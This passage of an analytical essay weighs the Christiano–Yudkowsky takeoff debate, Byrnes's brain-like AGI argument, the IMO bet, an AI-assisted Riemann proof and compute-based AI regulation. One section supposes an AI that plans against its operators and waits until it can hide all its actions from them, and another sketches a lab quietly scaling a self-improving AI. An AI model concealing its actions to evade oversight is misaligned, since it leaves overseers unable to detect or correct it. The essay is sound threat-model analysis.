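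Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run on one consumer gaming chip and even learn from scratch on it. Training it would take about a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train language models in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Byrnes also thinks that once the method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, so takeoff would be very fast even if the AI never improved itself.

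If he is right about the method, money would hardly be an obstacle. One commenter on the post estimated that the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 in five years. Another objected that brains depend on moving information between enormous numbers of connections, which graphics chips do poorly, and suggested that matching a brain would take about 5,000 chips. The commenter got that number from a chatbot and hadn't checked it. Even if it is correct, a well-funded start-up could rent that many chips.

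Byrnes addresses the objection, which he associates with Christiano, that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them many years earlier, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. He says people were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple and elegant framework.

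His better answer again relies on the cortex. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how it learns, and they haven't succeeded, so at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered. This is a good reason to think the search isn't over, but we can't infer much from it about who will finish, since the large laboratories can also hire neuroscientists.

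The best reply in the comments is from a reader named Ryan, who accepts for the sake of argument that a new method is coming. He says someone will have a worse version before anyone has the complete one. The worse version will probably need far more compute than the brain does, and developers may combine it with language models. He therefore expects that someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A simple core also doesn't imply quick progress. Ryan thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of innovations that were each useful on their own.

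Byrnes answered that a partial version might do nothing that language models can't already do. Nobody would be impressed until the method was nearly complete, and by then only those last few person-years of work would remain. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Ryan replied that this comparison suggests a different future, in which language models first automate a substantial share of human work. The new method then overtakes the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. A third commenter defended Byrnes with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might find that it doesn't work until the last piece is in place.

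The disagreement is largely about whether extra compute can make up for an algorithm that researchers only partly understand. If it can, the group with the largest cluster builds AGI first, and the frontier-scale objection holds even if the method changes completely. The transformer fits this pattern because, by the extrapolation above, an LSTM could have matched it with several hundred times the compute. SSI, whose research also draws on the brain, is acting as though it expects the same, since it is buying ten times more compute before showing any public results. But if a brain-like method is useless until its last part is in place, a large cluster gives no head start, and a small team could find that part first.

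## Whether a large project can still take the world by surprise

If extra compute can make up for imperfect understanding, the first AGI will probably come from one of the largest laboratories. The frontier-scale objection still requires an argument that a large project would surprise the world less. Christiano thought the surprise would be limited because outsiders would see the spending, a slightly weaker system would come first, and rivals would be close behind. Yudkowsky disputed all three reasons, and most of his replies apply to a company with a million chips as much as to a small team in a basement.

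### What visible spending tells outsiders

Christiano expected the run-up to be easy to notice. In the first of the 2021 debates, he and Yudkowsky discussed what it would look like for things to "get crazy". Christiano suggested that Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers would be expanding fast enough to bid up the prices of their inputs, and speculation on AI companies would be financing still more research.

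Yudkowsky doubted that people would react sensibly to what they saw. Covid-19 had come in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their usual pace. When Christiano and colleagues resumed the debate on 20 September, share prices were swinging over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky had been reading about the company for several weeks. If investors in such busy markets could respond so late to public news, he saw no reason to expect them to respond early and smoothly to AI. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5 per cent between Friday and Tuesday. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about that size was close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

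Much of the run-up Christiano predicted has since happened, but outsiders can't tell how close a company is to AGI from its spending on chips. OpenAI's $50 billion of compute for 2026 would look the same from outside whether AGI were three months or ten years away.

### How much earlier the weaker system comes

Christiano's argument about predecessors starts from a graph of how long the AI available at each date would take to foom if left to improve itself. He guessed that this time halves each year as hardware and software improve. A month is about five halvings from a day, so an AI that could foom in a month would exist about five years before one that could do it in a day. Going from two years to two hours would take about 13 years.

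Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but he did not agree that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. Cotra worked out where Yudkowsky and Christiano differed. Some systems would never foom however long they ran, so their time to foom is infinite. At some point that time becomes finite for newer systems, and Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be fairly short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink.

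Yudkowsky's reason was that feedback loops have thresholds, as in his example of the nuclear pile. Suppose 1,000 atoms split, and each fission sets off an average of 0.999 new ones. After 1,000 generations about 368 atoms are splitting, and after 10,000 the reaction has died out. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, the same 1,000 fissions become about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. The two piles are almost identical, but someone who had seen only the first would never have seen growth like the second's. For AI, the factor is the amount of further progress that each unit of AI-made progress produces. Improvement grows without human help if the factor is above 1, but peters out below 1 unless people keep adding to it.

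But Christiano can answer with the same arithmetic. Below the threshold, one unit of human progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − k) units, where k is the multiplication factor. At 0.9 that is 10 units, and at 0.99 it is 100. An AI very close to the threshold would already have multiplied its laboratory's output many times over, which the staff could hardly overlook. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago relied on the same effect in 1942. They measured the neutrons as they added layers to their pile, and could predict which layer would start the chain reaction, while the public knew nothing. Insiders who take measurements therefore get warning of a gradual approach, but outsiders get it only if the insiders tell them. If a single insight moved the factor from 0.5, where one unit becomes two, to 1.1, even the insiders would have little warning.

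### Most of the technology and little of the impact

Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that a system with most of the technology must have much of the effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He thought the gap could be especially wide for an AI that wanted to act against its operators. Such an AI would do nothing if it could hide only 95 per cent of its actions, because it would expect to be caught, but it would act if it was sure it could hide everything.

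Christiano replied that he had no strong view about technology shared between systems. He claimed that earlier systems could achieve practically the same results as the decisive one. He thought chimpanzees were a poor guide because evolution had not selected them for usefulness, whereas engineers would try to make every early AI useful. Yudkowsky answered that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain had still made possible an enormous range of new abilities, so such additions must exist, regardless of what evolution selected for.

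Christiano seems right that the Bitcoin example proves little, since Bitcoin took years to matter. The example of the concealed AI is harder for him to answer. In that example, the predecessor's ability rises smoothly but its behaviour changes suddenly, and the people watching would see nothing wrong until the end.

### Unused prototypes and long leads

A predecessor can also exist and go unused. Yudkowsky expected the company that ended the world to have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later. In another of his sketches, DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments. The next version is much better at redesigning AI, so the team gives it ten times the computing time while debating whether to tell Holden Karnofsky. They decide not to tell him, and the AI builds something far more general.

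Christiano agreed with part of this. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. He also found it coherent, though unlikely, that AI might automate software research before it had much effect on the physical economy. But he resisted the idea that a powerful new method could go unfunded. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he argued that even if a method were not the best way to do anything profitable, plenty of people would already be extremely excited if it came within a factor of four of the best on tasks they cared about.

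Rivals may not stay close either. Yudkowsky pointed to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which led competitors who were investing billions, as Intel had before it. Christiano thought overtaking TSMC was worth far less than building AGI would be, so fewer people were trying. But he also guessed that Nvidia would lose its lead in graphics chips, which he said let it charge about ten times what the chips cost to make. Five years later Nvidia still dominates the market for AI chips, despite how much its competitors stand to gain.

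A lead like Nvidia's is public, so its existence surprises nobody, but it could still become decisive if progress sped up. If the leader's AI doubles its output every three months, a company six months behind trails by a factor of four. If the output doubles every month, the same company trails by a factor of 64.

None of these replies requires the team to be small. Thresholds, hidden prototypes and lasting leads could all occur inside the richest company in the world, so assuming a large project does little to guarantee a warning. That assumption mainly weakens Yudkowsky's appeal to neglected paths, because a large laboratory working on the mainstream path doesn't need to find a neglected one.

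### Models the laboratories had not released

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced within three days of each other that they had models that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Both models were experimental, and OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders therefore knew about the ability well before they could use it, but only because the companies chose to announce it. The short gap between the two announcements supports Christiano's argument about rivals.

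A case from August 2026 is less reassuring. Anthropic published a result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Its model Claude had found the result while trying and failing to settle the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the work came from an unreleased research version of Claude, and that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. About three months later, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude, and computer checks confirmed it. The weaker system's result did come first, and was public, but a sensible reader of the news in August would not have expected the proof by November.

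Outsiders have a harder time telling how much AI is speeding up AI research. Christiano's milestone was an AI that makes the whole field progress twice as fast, even with every practical bottleneck. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this, because if programming takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind gave a more useful kind of figure for AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. AI has taken on much more of this work since, but a laboratory that reached Christiano's milestone would not have to disclose it.

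### The Riemann forecast

Yudkowsky had brought up the Riemann hypothesis in 2021 while looking for events that would favour one picture over the other early enough to matter. He thought a machine could prove it long before AI changed the economy. He imagined Jeff Bezos being so impressed by the proof that he put $50 billion into a successor system, which then ended the world.

Christiano gave a probability of 1/3 that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7 per cent a year in gross world product. He supposed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 per cent. Yudkowsky was confident that the growth would not come first, but he was not sure that anyone would produce a proof before the world ended. He put the chance of a proof at perhaps 65 per cent if AGI was relatively far off and 40 per cent if it was about five years away. He asked whether Christiano would at least agree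 that a proof before rapid growth sounded more like the world Yudkowsky expected. Christiano said that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he was unsure how closely formal mathematics was tied to economically useful work and expected 7 per cent growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis discovered with Claude, which he said took up more than 250,000 pages (Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day it had passed formal checks that included two independent verifiers, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The same day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib,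 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). World output had grown by about 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, so the proof came before any sustained growth of 7 per cent.

That slightly favours Yudkowsky. If we read his 40 to 65 per cent as the chance he gave this order of events, the order was between 1.2 and 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. People could also dispute whether a proof by a mathematician and an AI together counts as automated.

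Perhaps more importantly, Christiano said he would suspect that he was living in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked able to do much more than it achieved in practice, with systems that seemed very smart but added little value. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while the world economy grows at its usual rate fits part of that description. But he also named slow growth of the AI industry as a sign, and the industry has grown extremely fast.

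The proof is little evidence that a small team could build AGI first. Only one mathematician announced it, but he used a model from one of the field's biggest spenders on compute.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about the Olympiad. In November 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 4 per cent. He raised this to 8 per cent after looking through past papers and finding that solving four of the six problems was often enough. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. Christiano set out the terms of a bet the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal within the contest's time limits. They staked no money. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit for a win, because he had thought it twice as likely, and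 Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit otherwise.

Yudkowsky won the bet in the last eligible year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which is consistent with Christiano's separate forecast of only a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

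Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling. But he also said the bet would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had yet invested in theorem proving. Epoch AI also suggests caution, because the medal depended partly on that year's choice of problems. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved.

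The result did surprise people well placed to predict it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei recalls that when he joined OpenAI, he thought IMO gold in 2025 was really unlikely. He later became part of the core team that achieved it. That team had only three people, as a basement project might, but it used OpenAI's models and chips, and Google got the same score.

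### Compute limits and curbs on research

Current laws mostly rest on the assumption that dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A basement team would fall below both compute thresholds. But the California law partly guards against surprise from large companies, which must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

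Yudkowsky and MIRI want far lower limits because they don't trust the assumption to last. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published that November would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach that cap.

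Better algorithms would steadily weaken any fixed cap on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then after about 15 months a run at the cap could match an earlier run that used ten times as much. At MIRI's estimate of 60-fold, that would take about seven months. The draft treaty therefore restricts algorithm research as well as chips.

Christiano's concession about a sudden takeoff suggests that if governments held AI research back for years under this approach and the agreement then collapsed, companies might make up the lost progress very quickly. But chip limits alone are not enough for someone who takes the basement scenario seriously. Byrnes expects researchers to build brain-like AGI with roughly ten H100s, which is below the treaty's limit, so only the restrictions on research would hinder them.
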